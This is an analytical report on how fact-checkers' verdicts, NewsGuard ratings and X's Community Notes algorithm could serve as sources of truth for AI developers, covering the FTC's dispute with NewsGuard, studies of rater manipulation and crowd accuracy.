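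The study measures reach, not accuracy. If AFP had wrongly rated a true story "false", Meta would have shown that story to fewer people, and the researchers' method would have counted the drop as part of the programme's success. A developer can also learn very little about chatbots from the 8% figure, because in a chatbot a fact-checker's verdict can determine the whole answer instead of competing with the post it corrects.

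### PolitiFact's ratings as an answer key

DeVerna and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, graded 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek against PolitiFact's verdicts. They gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, and required it to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information". In some runs the model could search the web. In others, the researchers also gave it summaries of the PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim.

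| Set-up | Same rating as PolitiFact |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 27% |
| Answering "false" every time | 31% |
| o1, a reasoning model, alone | 42% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% |
| GPT-4o with PolitiFact summaries | 86% |
| GPT-4o with both | 92% |

The second row is calculated from the mix of ratings in the sample. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the test still shows what happens when fact-checkers' ratings are used as an answer key.

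A model's rating can differ from PolitiFact's even when the model has the facts right. The best set-up matched 98% of PolitiFact's "false" ratings but only 64% of its "pants on fire" ratings, and the other figures suggest that it rated most of the rest "false". The two ratings differ only in whether the claim is ridiculous. A model that rates a "pants on fire" claim "false" has correctly classified it as untrue, but is marked wrong, just as it would be if it had rated the claim "true". In an earlier test that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false. On the six-level scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47%, depending on the rating.

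Some mismatches may come from the questions, which gave the models no dates. For example, Bernie Sanders said in January 2016 that he had "a D-minus voting record from the NRA", the gun lobby, and PolitiFact rated this mostly true. Whether such a claim is true depends on the year, so a model that assumes the wrong year can answer incorrectly without misjudging any evidence.

Mismatches of several levels would be more informative. A model that calls a claim "mostly true" when PolitiFact rated it false has probably relied on misleading information, or on information that PolitiFact didn't have. A developer who uses such a key should count large and small mismatches separately, and read the large ones before deciding who made the mistake.

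A match with PolitiFact's verdict can mislead too, because the models could often just copy it. Each summary ended with the verdict in brackets, and the right summary was among the six that the model received for 98% of claims. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports an average improvement of 233% from the summaries on a measure that gives all six ratings equal weight. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. That may be true, but the test can't establish it because the summaries included the verdict along with the evidence. Web search raises the same doubt, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

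The test shows that a model can look up existing verdicts well, but when the search for summaries missed the right article, models often chose a rating instead of answering "not enough information". A chatbot built this way would hide the gaps in its fact-checkers' coverage.

### Dependence on one customer

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States and replace it with a system modelled on X's Community Notes. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had built. Indicator notes that he gave no evidence.

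The fact-checkers mainly answered a different charge, censorship. "Fact-checkers never censored anything", said Neil Brown, the president of Poynter. "And Meta always held the cards." The programme's rules support him. If the system punished too many harmless posts, it did so through Meta's penalties and matching software. But a fact-checker who removes nothing can still be biased. Brown answered that charge by saying that the partners worked independently and showed their sources.

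It is hard to tell from a list of verdicts whether fact-checkers are biased. If one party's supporters got more "false" ratings, they may have shared more false posts, or the checkers may have scrutinized their posts more. Meta's ten US partners included The Dispatch, a conservative publication, and Check Your Fact, an offshoot of the conservative Daily Caller. This makes a uniform bias less likely but doesn't rule out a lean in the group as a whole. A better test would give the same claims, without the speakers' names, to checkers of different politics, and Meta could have paid for one at any time in the eight years it ran the program.

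Meta's motives for closing the programme are also in dispute. Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump said, "Probably, yeah." *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, an academic article, argues that Meta was courting favour with right-wing politicians. If so, pressure on Meta, which paid the fact-checkers, was enough to end the arrangement in a whole country without any need to pressure the fact-checkers themselves.

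Meta's funding also gave it indirect influence over what its partners checked, though the fact-checkers who criticised it in January 2025 did not accuse it of dictating verdicts. A partner that depends on Meta's fees has a reason to work on viral hoaxes, which Meta pays for, and less reason to work on politicians' speeches, which Meta exempts. Some partners had little other income. Meta was the main source of revenue for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, according to *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026).

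Indicator reported that Meta renewed many of its fact-checking contracts outside the United States through the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. Meta also plans to introduce its crowd system worldwide. Outsiders can't easily judge what the lower fees buy. XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn* reports that a representative of Demagog, Meta's Polish partner, cited a confidentiality clause when asked about its arrangement.

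A fact-checker whose main customer was an AI developer would be in the same position, but the public would find it harder to notice if the developer dropped the verdicts it disliked. Facebook users could see the label and click through to the article, while an AI system's users would see no label or link for a verdict used in training.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018 by the journalists Steven Brill and L. Gordon Crovitz, rates sources instead of claims. Its analysts score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners. One score applies to everything a site publishes, so this method covers much more than fact-checking individual claims, but it is cruder because a site with a high score can still be wrong about a particular story. NewsGuard rates more than 35,000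 publishers and sells subscriptions to readers and licences to companies. Advertisers use the ratings to keep their advertisements off unreliable sites.

Conservative outlets with low scores objected, and in November 2024 two Republican officials supported them. Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote that it had "led collusive ad-boycotts". Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

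On 20 May 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It had 31 items and covered records going back to 2018 on how NewsGuard arrives at its ratings, whom it talks to and who its customers are. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. In January 2026, FTC staff narrowed the demand considerably, and NewsGuard asked the Commission to cancel the rest.

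The FTC allowed two advertising groups, Omnicom and IPG, to merge on the condition that the new company did not steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. In September 2025, after comments from Newsmax and other conservative organisations, it expanded the forbidden grounds to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and adherence to journalistic standards, both of which NewsGuard measures.

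NewsGuard, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. NewsGuard claimed that the FTC was retaliating against it for its perceived opinions, that the agency's investigation was unjustified and too burdensome, and that the agency had written and then amended the merger condition to shut out NewsGuard's ratings (FIRE, 2026).

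In March, the Commission refused to cancel the demand. Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers, using shared lists of unsuitable sites. Rival companies that jointly boycott a supplier can break competition law whatever their reasons. NewsGuard's was one of 17 outstanding demands, and other recipients had published nothing like its ratings, so in Ferguson's view retaliation could not explain the demands. He added that the merger condition didn't name NewsGuard, and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published in the nine months since the demand arrived.

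The argument about boycotts is serious and would justify asking who had agreed to use the ratings, but it is a weaker defence of the merger condition. A rule against collusion would forbid agencies to coordinate, whatever list they used. The FTC's wording singles out judgments about accuracy, which it classes as viewpoints, alongside other "politically or ideologically contested facts". On that reading, marking a site down for publishing false stories is a political act. A federal judge had already expressed concern about the FTC's similar demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, in a decision the FTC is appealing.

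On 16 April 2026, the FTC withdrew its demand, telling the court that it no longer needed the records because three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had accepted the same kind of condition in a settlement. They may not steer advertising by such judgments unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made its position worse because it now risked losing more customers, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC while the case continued because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but she left NewsGuard free to ask again.

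NewsGuard appealed at once and in May asked the appeals court to expedite the case (Perlman, 2026, *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked*). By early October, a panel of judges had heard the case and questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC had done (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The appeal still appears to be pending. The demand is no longer in force, but the conditions on the advertising companies remain.

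Ferguson's remark that NewsGuard kept publishing as before is some evidence that the pressure didn't change its ratings. The pressure affected the company's customers and costs instead. NewsGuard said its legal expenses had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. The conditions don't apply to AI developers. But even the narrowed demand covered the names of companies that use NewsGuard's reliability ratings, and a developer that wants to sell to the federal government might well hesitate to be on that list.

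### What AI developers license

There is little public evidence that AI developers license fact-checks or source ratings. The clearest case is Microsoft. Kane and McCoole (2023), in *Why the ‘Wisdom of the Crowd’ Can’t Make Generative AI Safe*, an article promoting NewsGuard's services, wrote that Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, was trained on NewsGuard's data. They cited the news site Semafor, which had praised the chatbot's "transparent, clear Bing results". That description fits a search tool that shows or ranks sources by their ratings at least as well as it fits a model trained on those ratings, and only the search tool could use an updated rating without retraining. It is unclear whether the arrangement still exists.

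Kane and McCoole describe three ways developers can use NewsGuard's services. Source ratings can help fine-tune a model so that it learns to prefer reliable sites. Developers can use a catalogue of false stories, with typical wording and links, in a filter that checks the model's answers before users see them. NewsGuard's analysts can also test a model by prompting it to repeat such stories. In their tests in early 2023, ChatGPT repeated 80 of 100 false stories with GPT-3.5 and all 100 with GPT-4, and Google's Bard repeated 76.

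Those models are long out of date, but the test's design is still instructive. NewsGuard chose the stories, wrote the prompts, judged the answers and sold a filter as the remedy. All 100 stories were false, so a model that denied every story would have got a perfect score. A developer who buys both the filter and the test from one supplier will find out whether the model has learned that supplier's verdicts, but little about whether those verdicts are right.

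Developers can also use fact-checkers' work without a contract. DeVerna and colleagues collected PolitiFact's whole archive from its public website, and OpenAI's search models cited PolitiFact more than any other source. Users who get a fact-check's findings from a chatbot may not visit the site that paid for it. If Meta's fees keep falling and AI developers don't replace them, fact-checkers will produce fewer new verdicts for chatbots to use.

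## How Community Notes turns ratings into a verdict, and how raters can distort it

X launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta has since copied it to replace its American fact-checkers, and TikTok and Google have built similar systems. Ordinary users write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other users rate the notes. Software turns the ratings into a score for each note, which determines whether the public sees it, without any employee ruling on the disputed claim.

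The pilot version counted votes, and a note passed if 84% of its raters found it helpful. A vote count is easy to rig, particularly if the code and the ratings are public, as X's team wanted them to be. In an interview, *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, say they tried several kinds of scoring rule before settling on a *bridging algorithm*, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Meta requires the same kind of agreement for its own notes, according to its *Community Notes* page.

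### From draft to display

Suppose someone posts on X that childhood vaccines cause autism, and a reader wants to add a note saying that decades of studies have found no link. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), the reader needs an account active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record with X. New contributors start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. AI systems now write notes too, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes.

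Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They can rate any note, but X also suggests notes to them through a "Needs Your Help" feed. According to X's documentation, the feed favours notes on recent posts that are likely to spread. As ratings come in, the software rescores the note and gives it one of three statuses. The shares below come from *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 1.85 million notes that X had published data on by January 2025.

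| Status | Who sees the note | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Needs More Ratings | Contributors only | 88.1% |
| Currently Rated Helpful | Everyone, under the post | 7.9% |
| Currently Rated Not Helpful | Contributors who click to open it | 4.0% |

Since March 2025, X has waited half an hour before showing any note that qualifies as helpful, so that it can collect more ratings. It waits up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will lose that status. Ratings that arrive after the note appears can make it disappear again, until X locks its status after two weeks.

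X keeps changing the details of Community Notes. In November 2025 it announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). But in July 2026 Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, still described the formula below as the system's core.

### The scoring formula

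X's team first set out the method in *Birdwatch* (2022). The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and it predicts every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The global mean is how favourably contributors rate notes in general.
- The rater intercept is how lenient this contributor is compared with others.
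- The rater factor is the contributor's position on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor is the note's position on the same scale. If both are positive or both negative, their product is positive and the model expects a better rating.
- The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model has allowed for lenient raters and shared viewpoints. This is the note's score.

The software places contributors on a scale by finding the division in their ratings that best explains who disagrees with whom. That division is usually political, although nobody tells the software which contributors are on the left or the right. X uses only one scale because, as Selvam and colleagues explain, a model with several might start rewarding agreement between people who differ over tone or humour.

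The software has to estimate all these numbers at once. It looks for the set that makes the following sum, taken over every rating, as small as possible:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (global mean² + rater intercept² + note intercept²) + 0.03 × (rater factor² + note factor²)

The first term is ordinary least squares, which penalises bad predictions. The other terms are *regularisation*, a penalty on large numbers that keeps a few ratings from having too much influence on the model. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors. When either a note's quality or its raters' politics could explain its popularity, the model will therefore mostly attribute it to politics.

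Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, the global mean is 0.2 and every rater's intercept is 0.1. Contributors belong to two camps, A with a factor of +1 and B with a factor of −1. The example leaves out the penalties for now.

Everyone in camp A rates a note 1, and everyone in camp B rates it 0. The model can predict both ratings exactly:

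- Camp A: 0.2 + 0.1 + note intercept + note factor = 1
- Camp B: 0.2 + 0.1 + note intercept − note factor = 0

Adding the two equations gives a note intercept of 0.2, and subtracting them gives a note factor of 0.5. The note stays hidden because its intercept is too low and its factor is too high.

The number of raters in each camp doesn't appear in the equations. If camp A supplied 90% of the ratings, the note's average rating would be 0.9, enough to pass the pilot's 84% rule, but its intercept would still be 0.2. A second note, which camp A rates 1 and camp B rates 0.8 on average, also averages 0.9 if the camps are the same size. But its intercept is 0.6 and its factor is 0.1, so X shows it.

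Selvam and colleagues picture this as a graph with raters' factors on the horizontal axis, their ratings on the vertical axis, and a straight line of best fit. The slope of the line is the note's factor. The note's intercept is the line's height in the middle, where a rater with no lean would be, minus the global mean and the rater's leniency. Adding raters at one end doesn't raise the middle of the line if ratings at the other end stay at the bottom.

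The penalties matter most when one camp hasn't rated the note. If only camp A has rated it, and everyone in that camp gave it a 1, any intercept and factor that add up to 0.7 will fit the ratings. X's penalties make the factor five times as large as the intercept, so the factor is about 0.57 and the intercept about 0.11. The note stays hidden until camp B rates it too. The penalties also make X stricter about lukewarm support. If two equal camps rate a note 1 and 0.5, its intercept would be 0.45 without the penalties and is 0.39 with them, just below the threshold.

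X has added many rules to this core. It runs several versions of the model on different regions and topics (X, 2025). The "incorrect" tag is the closest thing in the system to a direct vote on accuracy. X sets a higher threshold for a note if an unexpected number of raters apply that tag, particularly raters who would not normally use it (X, 2025).

### Helpful to both camps, but is it true?

A high score means that people who usually disagree found a note helpful, and the formula doesn't consider evidence for the note's claims. Accuracy is one reason why they might agree, and Baxter argues that it is the main one, because opponents "really tend to only agree" on notes that are also very accurate. Studies of real notes are needed to show how often that holds, since the formula itself allows a false note to score high or a true note to score low.

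A true note can fail because one camp doesn't like it. Suppose the two camps in the worked example split over the note on vaccines as Democrats and Republicans did in the Annenberg survey, with average ratings of about 0.75 and 0.33. The note's intercept would be 0.24 and its factor 0.21. Its factor is well within the limit for partisanship, but X would still hide it because too few people on either side approved of it. Contributors are not a sample of the public, so a real note might do better. But ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.

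X's team accepts this drawback. Coleman questions whether there is any point in displaying a correct note that won't inform people, and says notes that readers consider unfair could reduce trust in the whole system. That is reasonable for a social network, which can show a post without a note. But a chatbot has to say something to the parent who asks about vaccines. If it took its facts only from displayed notes, it would have no verdict on vaccines and autism, because a note defending the CDC's new wording would probably not be displayed either.

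A false note can also pass if both camps share the mistake, because a bridging algorithm corrects only for partisan error. If contributors on both sides made the same mistake as the experts who passed the claim about Iran's missile programme, the note would get the same score as a true one.

Developers could also misread the statuses. "Needs More Ratings" doesn't mean that a note is false, since it covers notes that few people have rated, notes that the camps disagreed about and notes that everyone found mediocre. "Currently Rated Helpful" applies to the note, not the post, and some notes argue that a post is *not* misleading. A developer who labelled a post "false" whenever it had a displayed note would contradict those notes.

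### How often the algorithm makes mistakes

X's notes have no known correct verdicts to check against, so it is hard to tell how often the software misjudges them. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by simulating the notes and the raters. They gave each note a true intercept and factor, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. The simulated raters rated the notes based on these values, with some randomness, and the researchers tested whether X's open-source code could recover the true values from the ratings alone.

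A typical run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as real ratings. A note counted as helpful if its true values satisfied X's display rule. The simulation therefore tests how well the software applies its own standard, not whether that standard identifies accurate notes.

The two error rates that matter most are *suppression*, the share of helpful notes that the software fails to publish, and *pollution*, the share of published notes that are unhelpful. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes are helpful. With 40% suppression, the software publishes 120 of them. If it also publishes 10% of the 800 unhelpful notes, another 80 appear. Pollution is then 40% (80 of the 200 published notes), even though the software kept out 90% of the unhelpful notes.

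Truong and colleagues report that, even with only honest raters, suppression stayed above 40% in all the realistic conditions they tested, though elsewhere they put both error rates at 30–40% in the mildest condition. Suppression rose above 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. Pollution reached almost 80% when the notes themselves were highly polarised. Both rates rose when raters stuck to notes from their own side and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side. Polarisation among the raters reduced pollution, which partly supports Baxter's view that bridging almost works better when people are divided.

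The software did far better in a small test in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, with 1.3% suppression and 7% pollution. In the realistic runs, an average rater judged about 170 of 20,000 notes, less than 1%, so the software had much less data for estimating which way each rater leaned. The missing ratings are the most likely reason for the gap, but they may not explain all of it, because the small test also used a different mix of notes.

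These mistakes were less serious than they look from the percentages. With honest, unpolarised raters, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. Many of the "unhelpful" ones were probably almost helpful enough, or useful but slightly too slanted. A developer who trains on displayed notes could tolerate these errors more easily than the gaps left by suppressed notes.

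### How a minority can block a note

Truong and colleagues then added saboteurs, who rated most notes honestly but, without coordinating, marked down those they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. When the saboteurs marked down helpful notes about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

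Other saboteurs targeted only helpful notes that leaned a certain way, as partisans might to protect their own side's posts. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every helpful note with that lean, without affecting notes with the opposite lean. They needed fewer people if the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by the notes' lean. Depending on the mix, between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes.

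X tries to filter out bad raters by ignoring contributors if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual verdicts. Truong and colleagues blame the breakdown on this filter, which works until there are enough saboteurs to shift the verdicts and then no longer excludes them. But they got much the same results in supplementary tests with the filter switched off, so its failure can't be the whole explanation.

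The worked example suggests a simpler one. Camp B kept a note hidden with a tenth of the ratings, because the algorithm treats steady opposition from one group as a sign that the note is partisan, whatever the group's reasons. It may therefore treat saboteurs who reliably reject helpful notes as a camp with its own point of view, and the rule that stops a large camp from forcing a note through then lets this small group block notes.

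The percentages are not a forecast for X. Twelve per cent of the 1.15 million people who had rated notes by June 2025 would be nearly 140,000 saboteurs, and nobody knows how many there are. The simulated saboteurs could also recognise a helpful note perfectly, which real ones can't. But the simulation spread them at random over all the notes, whereas a real campaign would concentrate on the few it cared about and need far fewer people. Truong and colleagues also made the honest raters behave as X's formula assumes, with viewpoints on a single scale, which should have made the software's task easier than in real life.

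### Pushing a weak note over the line

*Gaming Consensus* is the closest thing to a reply from X's team. Selvam and colleagues don't dispute the simulations, and they describe their own paper as complementing that concurrent work. They studied the opposite danger, that a coordinated group could get a poor note displayed by making it appear to have support from both camps. They took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to cross the threshold.

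| Note's score before the attack | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift over the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

The lower figures apply if attackers can imitate only a moderate range of viewpoints, and the higher ones if they can imitate a wide range. The attack works on notes that already have a fair amount of support, not on those that people on both sides dislike. Some of the vulnerable notes may deserve to be displayed, since "poor" here means only that the score was low.

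Ten ratings is very few for a system with more than a million raters. But Selvam and colleagues consider only the core formula, without X's other defences or the ratings that come in after a note is displayed. A displayed note attracts more ratings from honest contributors, who can vote it down again. This eventually protects X's readers, but it would not protect a developer who had copied the note into a training set the day it appeared.

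They also found that in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. This happens because the score comes from the height of a fitted line, and one low rating at the far end can tilt the line so that its middle rises. They call this property "arguably undesirable". It means a contributor can't always predict the effect of an honest vote.

### What has happened on X itself

In March 2025 Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked them to rate a Community Note "not helpful". The note corrected the channel's own post on X, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code word for methamphetamine. The note had earned helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it, and lost that status roughly a day after the appeal. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) reported the case and found at least 20 other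 appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel, The General.

The timing suggests a campaign, but the Kennedy note could have disappeared anyway. Notes often disappear without any known campaign. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Notes on health and politics were more likely to lose it, as were notes on posts by influential accounts.

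Displaying a note seems to attract more ratings and polarise them. When a note appeared, the number of new ratings rose by 39%, and by 90% for notes that later vanished. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, and those who usually disagreed became less so. Those who usually disagreed supplied only 8% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display, but when Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without their ratings, the scores of notes that had vanished rose the most.

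Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Removing the raters who liked a note least is bound to raise its score, whether or not their objections were valid. They also argue that the notes can't have been bad because most raters liked them, but a bridging algorithm is designed to reject majority approval as the standard. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish coordinated attacks from sincere disagreement in their data. X can't easily do so either, because a partisan who dislikes a note and someone following instructions on Telegram click the same button.

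A small number of volunteers also have a lot of influence without breaking any rules. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active ones rate in a more partisan way than the rest. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ten most active people, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) disappeared. This shows how much the results depend on those ten people, but it isn't evidence of abuse, since they may simply be diligent. Still, anyone who wanted to influence X's verdicts would have more effect with ten such accounts than with thousands of casual ones.

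### Safeguards, and which mistakes they prevent

X has added several defences to the core formula. Social Media Today reported that X now looks for suspicious correlations between the people who write and rate notes, and stops the ratings involved from helping a note qualify. Selvam and colleagues list other defences, including the *population sample filter*, which they developed. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X asked for, for example through notifications. If that score differs too much from the overall one, X doesn't display the note. Because attackers can't choose whom X asks, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same effect if X sampled 1% of contributors.

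| Safeguard | Keeps bad notes from appearing | Keeps good notes from being blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting raters who act together | Yes | Only if X discards their "not helpful" votes too |
| Rescoring without the 0.1% most active raters | Yes | No |
| Requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side | Yes | No |
| Population sample filter | Yes | No |
| Waiting 30 to 180 minutes before display | Yes | No, but fewer notes appear briefly and then vanish |

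Almost all of these add another test that a note must pass before the public sees it. They address the attack in *Gaming Consensus* much better than the suppression that Truong and colleagues simulated, and they may increase suppression a little, because good notes have to pass the same tests. The waiting period can also delay helpful notes. X set its prediction model so that it may delay up to 60% of the notes that end up with a stable helpful status, up from 25%. X evidently would rather show no note than a wrong one, and a developer who uses its verdicts adopts that preference.

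Community Notes is harder for X's owner to capture than a system in which the company writes the answers itself. According to Baxter and colleagues, X has no button for promoting or hiding an individual note and has never changed the status of one. X writes the scoring rules, and a new rule can change thousands of verdicts at once. But it publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the algorithm and check the results. Nobody outside the company could have checked the instructions that employees slipped into Grok's prompt in this way. The same openness helps attackers, who can study the rules to work out which notes they could sway.

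A developer who hired raters and ran a bridging algorithm on their answers could avoid some of X's problems. X depends on volunteers who choose what to rate. A developer could assign claims at random, so that a group could not coordinate to rate the same one, and could have everyone rate the same batch at the start to learn each person's viewpoint. The simulation in which everybody rated everything suggests that this would also make the scores more accurate. But because the developer would choose the raters, someone trying to control the verdicts would be more likely to do it by influencing who is hired than by organizing raters to act together.

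## What crowd verdicts get right and what they miss

In 2021, two American research teams compared crowd raters' verdicts with those of professionals and came to different conclusions.

### Hired crowds against fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The crowd was 1,128 Americans recruited online, who each read only the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles and rated how accurate they seemed. The researchers then averaged the ratings within small, politically balanced groups.

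The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49% of articles, and they gave three different verdicts on 9%. Their accuracy scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and at 0.56 on political articles. Allen and colleagues used 0.62 as the benchmark for the crowd. When people could see who had published an article, the average of eight ratings came close to it (0.58), and the average of 22 exceeded it (0.66).

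That comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because the researchers correlated its ratings with the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one fact-checker's ratings. By the same figures, a fourth fact-checker as good as the other three would correlate with that average at about 0.72. So 22 people reading headlines did slightly worse than one professional, though they came close for people who had done no research.

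The crowd did worst on the articles that divided the fact-checkers. When a crowd of 26 rated one article that most fact-checkers had rated true and one that they hadn't, it rated the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% where the fact-checkers were unanimous and at most 78% where they weren't.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, set a harder task. They took 135 popular articles from websites known for publishing false stories, and had about 90 Americans judge each one within 72 hours of publication, usually before any fact-checking outlet had looked at it. Fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common answer counted as correct. The researchers give the results in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021):

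| Who judged | Agreement with the fact-checkers' most common answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people, by their own most common answer | Below 63% |
| Only people who knew a lot about politics | 64% |
| Software trained on the crowd's answers, at best | 68% |
| One fact-checker | 72.8% (69.4% on the articles used to test the software) |

Godel and colleagues don't think either study refutes the other. The articles in their study all came from unreliable sites, whereas Facebook's set included articles from mainstream sites, which people judge more accurately. Many of Facebook's articles were also months or years old, so the truth was well established by the time anyone rated them. A developer who wants a crowd to write an answer key can wait for the facts to settle, as in the first experiment, but a chatbot answering questions about this morning's news can't.

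Both teams scored the crowd by its agreement with professional fact-checkers, so any case where the crowd was right and the fact-checkers were wrong counted against the crowd.

### How accurate the displayed notes are

Contributors to Community Notes choose what to rate and can look things up first, so their verdicts need a separate check. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, led from the University of California San Diego, checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. About half the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited weak ones such as blogs.

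One of the researchers said in UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". More than a third of the notes dealt with conspiracy theories. This probably explains much of the high score, since people who usually disagree can most easily agree about obvious falsehoods.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports worse results for health notes. The researchers' automated check of notes that people had rated helpful failed 11.7% on relevance, sometimes because the cited source had little to do with the claim, and 14.0% on correctness. The researchers suspect that raters reward fluent writing. The check used a language model, which may have misjudged some notes, but the result is a reason not to assume that 97.5% holds for health notes in general.

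For politics and most other subjects, the evidence is indirect. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected posts that X users asked Grok to verify in early 2026. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and on 1.6% of those it rated true. Grok rated about half of the posts true, so roughly a fifth of the displayed notes were on posts it had rated true. Over a third of those notes only added context or corrected a detail. The rest, about one in eight of all displayed notes, contradicted Grok's verdict, and either Grok or the note could have been right. Wack and Warren cite a study in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 58% of posts, about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another.

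### Silence and delay

Missing notes are a bigger problem than wrong ones. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, found that 8.3% of the notes written between January 2021 and January 2025 reached the public, after 26 hours on average. Several notes can compete for one post, so the share of posts is a fairer measure of coverage, but it depends heavily on which posts one counts:

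| Posts counted | Share with a displayed note |
|---|---|
| Posts on X for which someone had written a note, 2021–2025 | 13.6% |
| Posts on X that users asked Grok to verify, early 2026 | 3.3% |
| Posts on X that AFP's US bureau had debunked | 20.5% |
| Posts on Instagram that AFP's US bureau had debunked | 3.0% |

The last two figures come from an analysis Indicator published in September 2026. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Journalists had already published the evidence, so a contributor only had to link to it.

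A few very slow notes raise the average delay above the typical one. In Wack and Warren's data, half of the displayed notes appeared within about seven hours of the first question to Grok, and 83% within a day. That is still late for readers on X. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a post reaches 80% of its audience in 15 hours. Grok typically replied in 59 seconds. The delay in notes would hardly matter to someone compiling training data a month later.

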